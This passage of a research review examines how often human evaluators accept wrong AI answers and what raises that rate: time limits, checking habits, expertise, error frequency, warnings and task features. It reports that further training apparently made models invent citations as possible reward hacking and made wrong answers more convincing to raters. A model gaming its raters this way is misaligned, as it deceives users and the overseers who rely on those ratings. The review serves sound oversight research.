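
### Invented citations after further training

The same effect could appear in citations, because a rater who doesn't open a source can't tell whether it is real or invented. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% after basic training alone and 56.7% after the later stages.

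Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations and had no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. A rater who counts sources without checking them would presumably also favor answers that cite more.

Other findings fit the explanation less well. Naboulsi predicted that invention would increase most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. The later stages of training also include imitation of sample answers, which teaches a model to follow instructions. A model trained to supply what the user asks for may invent sources when it has none, even if raters never rewarded it for inventing them. Naboulsi therefore concludes that rewards may have caused the increase, but that this has not been proven and that proving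 it would require changing the reward during training. Wen and colleagues did change the reward and had people judge the results, but in the reading task they compared a perfect reward with one calculated without the story. A fairer test would use a reward model that is given the full story, and have people judge the answers before and after training.

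## Time, knowledge and the frequency of errors

False acceptance rates depend on the evaluators as well as the task. Evaluators in the studies so far ranged from crowdworkers to research mathematicians, and spent from under a minute to most of an hour on an answer. A difference in rates between two studies may come from these conditions rather than the tasks. Experiments that change one condition and keep the task the same can show how much that condition matters. Most of these experiments measure overreliance, because people answer before they see the AI's advice, so the effects may differ in size for evaluators.

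### Time limits

A time limit can make people follow wrong advice more often even when it leaves them enough time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave a verdict, saw the AI's, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their own. A correct decision earned them $0.50, but for a third of the reviews they had to make it within 30 seconds to get the money.

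Under the time limit, people gave up correct answers for wrong advice more often, especially when the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. They took only about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a limit, even though they had time to spare. Haduong and Smith attribute the change to rushing, and one participant admitted to just going with the AI's decision on the timed reviews. But greater deference can't fully account for the results, because people who saw explanations also became less likely to take right advice when their first answer was wrong. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

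When people see the AI's answer also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 316 people to solve logic puzzles with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, people overrelied more when the AI's recommendation appeared before they had answered than in the other arrangements, such as seeing it afterwards. Without time pressure, the order made no such difference. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, and that they stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry. Evaluators normally see the AI's answer from the start, so haste may affect them more than people in the usual advice experiment.

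A deadline may continue to affect people's behaviour after it is removed. In a separate experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer, their behaviour stayed much the same after it was switched off.

People under time pressure may not notice that they are deferring more to AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on judging tissue samples, time pressure raised reliance on the AI's estimate from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Participants' confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5). These averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether people accepted more wrong estimates.

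### The decision to check

Some people don't check an AI answer even when they can. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People could use any website, and a button beside the chatbot opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Eighty-two people opened at least one page other than an AI tool on every question, 63 never did, and 54 did so on only some questions.

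People were about as likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (p = 0.92), and which question they were answering made no difference either. Differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors in the statistical model did not explain. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

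People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check the answers. For each one-standard-deviation increase in trust, the odds of opening a non-AI page were about 15 times lower. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so part of this relationship may exist because people who looked up the answers found the chatbot's errors and then trusted it less.

Checking did not clearly help, as people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate (p = 0.66). This may be because of how Yazan and colleagues chose the questions. They looked for questions on which websites disagree, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's was Asian elephants, which also appears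 in many sources. A person who searched could easily find a page with the same wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people often treated one matching source as enough.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than from the checking itself.

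The chatbot's tone also had some effect. Half of the participants saw answers with an enthusiastic greeting, emotional words and emojis, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who saw neutral wording (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same (odds 1.9 times as high, p = 0.057), so the friendly tone probably made people readier to agree in general.

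The shares of participants who always or never checked may be different among ordinary users. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was recording them. Still, the results suggest that a longer time limit will do little to help people who don't intend to check.

### What evaluators know

Experienced doctors resist wrong AI advice better than beginners, but they still follow it often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

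| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong category. The false acceptance rates were therefore at most 80%, 75% and 55%.

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped almost only when it was wrong. If 2% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, the overall accuracy of the most and least experienced groups would differ by only about 3 percentage points. A hospital that tracked overall accuracy could easily miss the difference.

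*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

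*Black Box Warning* reports that, in patient care, clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) made by older software that reads electrocardiograms. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent data on language models. In the experiment, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites textbooks, guidelines and case reports. The doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

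When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The overreliance rate was therefore about 35%, but this leaves out cases where the doctor's first answer was also wrong. Judging from the reported counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors' first answers were right in 48 of these and wrong in 44. After seeing CORA's answer, the doctors kept 31 of the 48 right answers and corrected none of the 44 wrong ones. They ended up wrong in 61 of the 92, or 66%, compared with 48% before they saw CORA's answer. The false acceptance rate was at most 66%, since some of their wrong answers may have differed from CORA's.

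This suggests that knowing the answer to the particular question protects an evaluator, and that belonging to the right profession is not enough. Similarly, in the study by Palod and colleagues, among people who judged exam answers without explanations, those who knew how to solve the problem did far better. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience in Python helped programmers judge AI-written assertions.

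The doctors were more likely to follow CORA's advice, right or wrong, when they thought that at least one cited source supported it. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they saw support, compared with 34% if they saw none. But they also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases if they saw support, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw none. These last two groups are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so those already inclined to believe CORA may have been more likely to see support in its sources. An experiment that randomly varied the citations would give better evidence of whether they caused the difference.

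People who only feel that they know a subject may be more likely to accept wrong answers about it. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were more familiar with a topic were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. People who knew more technical terms about AI, such as "hallucination" and "token", were more likely to answer correctly in those cases, although they did not check more often.

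None of these studies gave doctors and lay people the same wrong answers to judge. Lay people can also fail to benefit from a capable model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of that gap must come from how people and models interacted, so it is a poor measure of how often people accept wrong answers.

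### When errors are rare

People have good reasons to accept more wrong answers when errors are rare. One is that a suspicious-looking answer is then more likely to be right after all. Signal detection theory shows how much this can matter. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln(w / (1 − w)) / d′

where w is the share of answers that are wrong. At w = 50%, the best cut-off is neutral (c = 0). As w falls, c becomes negative and the evaluator should accept more. The table shows the resulting false acceptance rates for two evaluators who know how common errors are and always use the best cut-off.

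| Share of answers that are wrong | False acceptance rate, d′ = 1.1 | False acceptance rate, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 10% | 93% | 54% |
| 2% | over 99% | 83% |

Both evaluators accept more wrong answers because rejecting every doubtful answer would mean rejecting too many right ones, not because they are careless. This changes if accepting a wrong answer does more harm. For example, if 10% of answers are wrong and accepting a wrong one is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best cut-off is zero again.

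The other reason is that rare errors take more effort to find. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and always reveals an error. An evaluator who checks every answer finds an error every ten minutes on average if half the answers are wrong, but only about every four hours if 2% are. Someone paid by the item loses money on nearly all of that checking. Evaluators who stop checking carefully also lower their d′, so the actual false acceptance rate could be higher than in the table.

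There is little evidence from work with AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists, in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 17%), a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result. The rate of accepting wrong predictions could be higher, because this count excludes cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake without AI.

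By this measure, the pathologists did much better than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, even though they encountered AI errors far less often. This doesn't refute the theory, because the two groups did different work with different tools, and researchers deliberately gave the radiologists wrong suggestions. To test the theory, researchers would have to give similar groups of evaluators the same wrong answers and vary only the number of right answers mixed in with them.

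People may base their expectations of an AI on their experience with it. After the experiment by Haduong and Smith, ten participants said they had relied on the AI because it had agreed with their first few judgements. That agreement was weak evidence of accuracy, because people do little better than chance on the task. A single early answer seems to matter less, since Yazan and colleagues found no clear effect of whether the chatbot's first answer was right. The rising approval of AI-written code among experienced reviewers would also fit, if they had learned from experience that errors were rare.

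Many experiments in this field make half the answers wrong so that researchers have enough errors to study. If evaluators notice or know how common errors are, they will be more suspicious than in ordinary use, and the experiment will underestimate the false acceptance rate for a model that is usually right. If they get no feedback and judge only a handful of answers, they may never notice the high error rate, in which case their expectations will come from the AI systems they already use.

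Applying a false acceptance rate from such an experiment to a more accurate model is therefore risky. When half the answers are wrong, the evaluator with a d′ of 2 accepts 16% of wrong answers and 84% of right ones. If these rates stayed the same for a model that errs 10% of the time, about 2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the evaluator adjusted to the rarer errors according to the theory, the share would be about 6%.

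### Pay and warnings

Financial penalties for errors make people slower, but not necessarily more accurate. For another third of the reviews in their experiment, Haduong and Smith kept the usual reward of $0.50 and added a penalty of $0.80 for each wrong decision. People spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They resisted wrong advice slightly less often when it came without an explanation or with one from ChatGPT.

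One likely reason is that the task was too hard, since people usually identify only about 55% of such reviews correctly, and trying harder doesn't help people who don't know how to read the clues. The penalty was also the same for following wrong advice as for ignoring right advice, so it gave people no reason to be more sceptical. A payment scheme that penalises only the acceptance of wrong answers would probably make it less frequent, but mainly by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

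Warnings can have the same limitation. Bo and colleagues tested ordinary advice and three versions meant to make people more careful. The first added a sentence reminding users to verify the information. The second highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the argument for an answer but not the answer itself, so people had to work it out. The table shows how often people followed advice that conflicted with their first answer to a law school test question.

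| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three reduced overreliance, but with highlighting or an implicit answer, people also followed less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues found that only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the rates of following right and wrong advice (p = 0.04).

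The reminder's success may be due to chance. Everyone answered the same two test questions. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across their two tasks, and only this one was significant. The improvement in d′ has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.0. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder had no significant effect on the ratio. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed message to lose its effect as users get used to it.

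On the test questions, people's confidence rose more after choosing wrongly between their own answer and the advice than after choosing correctly (p = 0.02). An evaluator's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which judgements need rechecking.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They found few direct studies, so they relied mostly on related experiments. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not see it. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific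 false claims.

Blanchard and colleagues explain such results by separating three things that studies often combine: doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. A warning may raise doubt without leading anyone to check, and a check may fail to find the error. Most of the studies they reviewed recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed.

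More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people in which situations an AI system tended to fail, and this helped them detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. People can use such information to decide which answers to check, whereas a general warning applies equally to every answer. But developers can provide it only if they know where their system fails, and that may change with each new model.

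Organisations also have a reason to weaken their warnings, since they advertise the same systems as reliable. A disclaimer may not protect them legally. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

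## Which task features predict false acceptance, and how large the gaps are

People accept wrong AI answers at rates from 13% to over 90%, but researchers measured these rates in different ways. The table lists the main studies, along with *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The "Measure" column shows which rates come from a calculation, and a dash means there is no figure for time.

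| Study and task | Means of checking | Time per answer | Evaluators | Errors | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: questions about a passage, before / after RLHF | Full passage | 3 minutes | 35 screened freelancers | Natural | False acceptance | 41–47% / 65–70% |
| Wen and colleagues: programs, before / after RLHF | Running the code | 10 minutes | 10 students | Natural | False acceptance | 30% / 48% |
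| Michael and colleagues: questions about an unseen story, human / GPT-4 adviser | Genuine quotations, questions to the adviser | No limit | Debating-team members and others | Assigned wrong answers | False acceptance | 40% / 13% |
| Kabir and colleagues: programming questions | Running the code, documentation | About 2 minutes | 12 programmers | Natural | False acceptance | 39% |
| Kaufman and colleagues: assertions about short functions | Working through the function | About 2 minutes | 86 programmers | Natural | False acceptance | 51% |
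| Palod and colleagues: exam problems | Explanations, own knowledge | About 2.5 minutes | 125 high-school graduates | Natural | False acceptance | 47–58% |
| Si and colleagues: factual claims | AI explanation | 1 minute | 16 crowdworkers | Natural | Agreement with a wrong verdict | 65% |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues: factual questions | Links in some groups | – | 308 people | Preselected | Agreement with a wrong answer | 68–83% |
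| Irons and colleagues: details from an article | Article / three paragraphs / AI explanation | 46 / 33 / 25 seconds | 54 people per group | Planted | False acceptance, calculated from approval and accuracy | 26% / 19% / 60% |
| Subbiah and colleagues: story summaries, Mechanical Turk / Upwork workers | Full story | – | Groups of workers | Natural | False acceptance, calculated minimum | 93% / 19% |
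| Saunders and colleagues: summaries | Full text | No limit | Contractors | Planted | Hidden flaw missed | 73% |
| Huang and colleagues: claims in research reports | Scientific literature | – | Published specialists | Planted | False acceptance, calculated bounds | 24–49% |
| *EduPanel*: ratings of teaching | Video | – | Experts | Planted | Error not flagged | 56% |

### The gap between reading and programming

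In the table, only Wen and colleagues tested two kinds of task. Before RLHF, their evaluators accepted 30% of wrong programs and 41% or 47% of wrong reading answers, a gap of 11 or 17 points. Each rate is based on roughly 100 wrong answers, so the 95% intervals are wide, about −2 to 25 points for the smaller gap and about 4 to 30 for the larger.

The gap may come mostly from how the two tasks were set up, rather than from the programs themselves. Evaluators of programs had more than three times as long as evaluators of reading answers, could earn three times as much for a correct verdict, and had studied a relevant subject. The two tasks also used different models. Every reading answer, unlike the programs, came with an argument in its favour.

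Differences in answer format make the comparison even harder. If readers guessed between the two options whenever they didn't spot a wrong answer, their 41% false acceptance rate means they spotted only 18% of wrong answers. The programmers' 30% rate could mean that they spotted 70% of wrong programs and accepted the rest, or that they spotted 41% and guessed on the rest. If they rejected most programs they were unsure about, they may have spotted even fewer.

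Discrimination (d′) gives a slightly fairer comparison because it separates evaluators' ability from their strictness. The published false acceptance and evaluation error rates imply a d′ of about 0.4 to 0.5 for reading and 0.8 to 0.9 for programs, although the two kinds of rate cover somewhat different sets of answers. Evaluators were probably better at telling right from wrong in programs than in reading answers, but they might have lost that advantage with only three minutes per program.

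Conditions within a task can affect the false acceptance rate more than the difference between these two tasks does. RLHF raised the rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, and evaluators accepted wrong programs from the model after RLHF slightly more often than wrong reading answers from the model before it. When Irons and colleagues varied only what people could consult, the rate for the same wrong answers ranged from 19% to 60%. The subject of a question therefore predicts the rate poorly unless the evaluator's situation is also known.

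### Similar people on nine datasets

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by recruiting people from the same pool for nine datasets. The 420 participants had experience evaluating AI and earned £15 an hour. They spent about three minutes on each question and could search the web or consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. In the first part of the study, they answered without seeing the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

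| Dataset | Questions | One person right | Majority of people right | GPT-5-mini right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Facts that require web searches | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| *QuALITY*, hard questions | Long texts | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
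| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |

The other three datasets asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, and individual people were right 44% to 78% of the time.

Accuracy varied by 70 points across the six datasets in the table, so differences between tasks can be very large even when the people are similar. These figures measure how well people answer questions, not how often they accept a wrong answer. The question formats also differed, and a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right when there are four options but almost none when the question requires a written answer. In GPQA Diamond, the right answer was always the first option, which may have affected the result.

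People tended to get the same questions wrong as the AI. Leaving out SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 31% of questions, and on 8.9% of all questions it was wrong while the majority of people were right. The majority was therefore right on about 29% of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, compared with about 60% of those it got right. This means that people who check an AI answer by working out their own are less likely to have a correct answer to compare it with when the AI is wrong.

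### What people did with wrong suggestions

Xu and colleagues then selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, taking the lowest tenth of most datasets and the lowest fifth of BIG-Bench. A new group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own answers. The results cover 122 of these questions because the researchers used the rest to adjust their methods.

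| GPT-5-mini's own answer | People right without help | People right with suggestions | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The improvement was significant when the model was right (p = 0.006) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.213), which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of overreliance. However, the study does not firmly establish that suggestions helped more when the model was right, because the two changes differ by about 12 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 26.

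People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Of the people who adopted a suggestion when the model's own answer was wrong, 22% still answered correctly, presumably because one of the two suggestions was correct even though the model's usual answer was not. People therefore took a wrong suggestion in about 48% of all responses where the model's own answer was wrong.

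Even this 48% does not measure how many people the suggestions misled, because many of those who accepted a wrong suggestion would otherwise have given some other wrong answer. On these questions, 81% of responses were wrong without help and 75% were wrong with suggestions.

The study's measure of overreliance therefore includes mistakes people might have made anyway. Nobody asked participants whether a particular answer was right, and seeing two competing suggestions may have reminded them that one must be wrong. The questions were also unusually hard for GPT-5-mini, which got only 38% of them right. People may respond differently to errors a model makes confidently.

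The effects seemed to differ between tasks. On eight of 30 FACTS Search questions, the majority answer was correct without help but wrong after people saw two wrong suggestions. This happened on only one of 30 QuALITY questions. A correct suggestion changed the majority answer from wrong to right on ten QuALITY questions but only one FACTS Search question.

Xu and colleagues attribute such patterns to the effort of checking. With a suggestion about a long text, people know what to look for and can confirm it quickly. On a tedious task, they may adopt the suggestion to avoid the work. But GPT-5-mini was also right about twice as often on the *QuALITY* questions as on the FACTS Search ones, which gave people more chances to benefit. The majority results are also unstable because there were so few questions. On the 20 FACTS Search questions in the main analysis, suggestions lowered the majority's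 accuracy from 45% to 30% but raised the average person's from 32% to 37%.

### A ranking of six predictors

The table ranks six features of an evaluation task by how strong the evidence is that each one predicts false acceptance. "Experiment" means researchers varied the feature while people judged the same questions. "Comparison" means the evidence comes from differences between people, tasks or studies, which may have other causes.

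| Feature expected to raise false acceptance | Evidence | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive argument comes with the answer | Experiment | 4 to 24 points |
| The evaluator has no useful source | Experiment | About 5 to 10 points |
| The evaluator cannot solve the problem | Comparison between people | 5 to 33 points in overall accuracy |
| The evaluator has no decisive check | Comparison between tasks | 11 to 17 points, with many other differences |
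| The answer contains many claims | Comparison within one study | Unclear |
| There is a lot of material per minute | Only plausible | Unknown |

### Arguments and sources

The clearest evidence about persuasive arguments comes from the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where changing only the arguments for the wrong options raised acceptance by about 24 points. Experiments that compared an explanation with no explanation found smaller increases: 4 points on exam problems, 5 points on the questions used by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, and 14 points on the claims used by Si and colleagues. Sampling error could explain some of these three differences individually, but all are in the same direction.

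Irons and colleagues found a far larger difference, but they changed two things at once. People who saw the AI explanation but couldn't consult the full article accepted 60% of wrong answers, compared with 26% for people who had the article. The missing article is unlikely to be the main reason, because people who saw only three paragraphs didn't have it either and accepted 19%.

The explanation also raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, to an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the article. People given the explanation did not trust it any more than the others trusted the article. Across all participants, those who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). Trust may have led people to accept answers, or accepting many answers may have convinced them that the AI was accurate.

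Explanations might do less harm if they let people gauge the model's uncertainty. A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers (described in UC Irvine, 2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but that changing the explanations in this way helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A source can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more cautious. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages agreed with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 5 points less often than people with no help, and with its right verdicts 18 points more often. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers, was about 0.65 higher, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.1. In the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though most people never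 opened one.

But a source may help little if the evaluator misses the relevant part or misjudges it. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage and still accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers. In *EduPanel*, experts flagged only 44% of the planted errors in the AI's ratings of teaching, and also flagged 10% of its correct ratings. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a clear bias towards acceptance.

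The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right. Counting only revisions would have shown almost no sign that they noticed the errors.

### The evaluator's own ability

People who could solve the problem themselves judged answers more accurately in all five groups that Palod and colleagues tested. The accuracy gap between those who immediately knew the answer and those who could not solve the problem ranged from 5 points in the group shown a reasoning trace to 33 points in the group shown no explanation. Some of these figures probably come from very few responses. For example, the 63.6% accuracy of people who knew the answer and saw a reasoning trace could be 7 correct verdicts out of 11.

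The share of accepted answers that were wrong followed the same pattern in the group without explanations: 29% when people knew the answer, 51% when they thought they might solve the problem with more time, and 54% when they could not solve it. People who thought they might solve the problem did hardly better than those who could not. These shares can't be converted into false acceptance rates unless we know how many of the AI's answers in each category were wrong.

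The gap was even larger in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time, while doctors who had first answered incorrectly still had a wrong answer at the end every time.

Ability may therefore be the most important of the six features, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for arguments and sources. Researchers did not control who knew the answer, and questions people know how to solve are probably easier to judge for other reasons too. An experiment could test the effect of ability by teaching half the participants how to solve a problem, then asking everyone to judge the same answers.

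### Checks that settle the question

An evaluator doesn't always need to be able to solve a problem to judge an answer to it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge model outputs on five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, geography, science questions, and changes to texts or data. The participants, mostly non-experts, could mark an output as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer, or say they were unsure.

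An anagram can be hard to solve but easy to check. One task was to rearrange "elmtweoascnednkg" into a word. The researchers estimated that people would expect an average person to fail this task 97% of the time, but if a model answers "acknowledgements", anyone can check it by comparing the letters. Another task, with an expected failure rate of 92%, was to name the most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto. To check that answer, the evaluator has to look up the city and also confirm that no larger city is within that distance.

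Zhou and colleagues looked for levels of difficulty at which people rarely accepted a wrong output. They found such levels only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, and they attribute this to those outputs being easy to check. People recognised when questions were hard but did not become suspicious enough to make up for the models' higher error rates on them.

Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that participants typically judged 10% to 40% of wrong answers to be right. Comparing tasks is not straightforward, because Zhou and colleagues expected easy questions to be safer partly because models make fewer errors on them. A low level of accepted errors may therefore reflect the model making few errors as well as people catching them. The models are also old, and the most recent is GPT-4 from 2023.

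The result still suggests that researchers should distinguish how hard a problem is to solve from how hard an answer is to check. The studies in the first table don't test this directly, because none of them randomly gave a decisive check to only some of the evaluators judging the same answers.

### Programs as a hard case

People often accept wrong answers even when they can check them. In the three programming studies in the table, evaluators accepted 30% to 51% of wrong answers, although anyone with a computer can run a program. Tests can prove that a program is wrong, but unlike checking an anagram, they can't prove that the answer is right.

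Suppose a wrong program gives the correct output for a share p of all inputs, and an evaluator tries n inputs at random. Then

chance that the wrong program passes every test = pⁿ

Evaluators in the pilot study by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 tests. A program that works on 30% of inputs has a 3% chance of passing three tests, but one that works on 90% has a 73% chance. An evaluator would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing the second program, and 299 to have the same chance with a program that works on 99% of inputs.

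Evaluators also don't choose inputs at random. Wen and colleagues describe two wrong programs for the same problem, one from before RLHF and one from after, that passed similar shares of the full set of tests (34.2% and 44.7%). The pre-RLHF program failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The post-RLHF program passed that test and two others, although it had only a 9% chance of passing three tests drawn at random from the full set. On another problem, an evaluator became completely certain that a program was correct after it passed four of their tests, but it passed barely a quarter of the full set.

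Running a program therefore helps evaluators most when the program fails often. The advantage of programs over reading could shrink as models write fewer programs that fail often.

Evaluators can also fail to use an available check that would prove an answer wrong. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, a single counterexample was enough to disprove an assertion, but programmers still accepted half of the wrong assertions.

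### Number of claims and amount of material

As with factual answers, the effect of the number of claims on false acceptance depends on how many of them are wrong.

Irons and colleagues provide some evidence because the same people judged both short answers, such as a location, and longer ones, such as a list of threats or a summary of findings. People were less accurate and less confident on the longer answers. Those given an AI explanation accepted far more of the longer answers than those given the article, so many of their additional mistakes were probably wrong answers they accepted. People who saw only three paragraphs accepted fewer of the longer answers than those given the article.

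The number of claims is only one possible reason for this difference. The study used just 15 answers, and the longer ones also required people to combine information from different parts of the article. A better test would add correct claims to an answer without changing the error in it.

Dividing a task into smaller parts does not necessarily help. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to break questions into an average of about nine parts and had people help with the parts where it was uncertain. On questions that GPT-5-mini had originally got wrong, 20.5% of the final answers were right, compared with 19.3% when people worked without help. However, GPT-5-mini put the final answers together, so it could have lost some of what people contributed.

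The amount of material evaluators had to read per minute does not explain the differences between the studies. Parrish and colleagues gave evaluators 90 seconds with passages from *QuALITY*, half the time that Wen and colleagues allowed. These evaluators accepted fewer wrong answers (28–32%, compared with 41–47% in Wen and colleagues' study before RLHF), probably because they also had well-chosen quotations and arguments for both options. The Mechanical Turk workers who judged summaries of short stories had only 767 words to read on average, yet accepted at least 93% of the unfaithful summaries.

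On half of the *QuALITY* questions, most readers who had less than a minute with the text chose a wrong option. Extreme time pressure clearly matters, though these readers were answering questions themselves rather than judging AI answers. In pilot tests by Parrish and colleagues, evaluators did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Researchers could measure how text length affects false acceptance by placing the same decisive passage in texts of different lengths and giving evaluators the same answer and the same amount of time.
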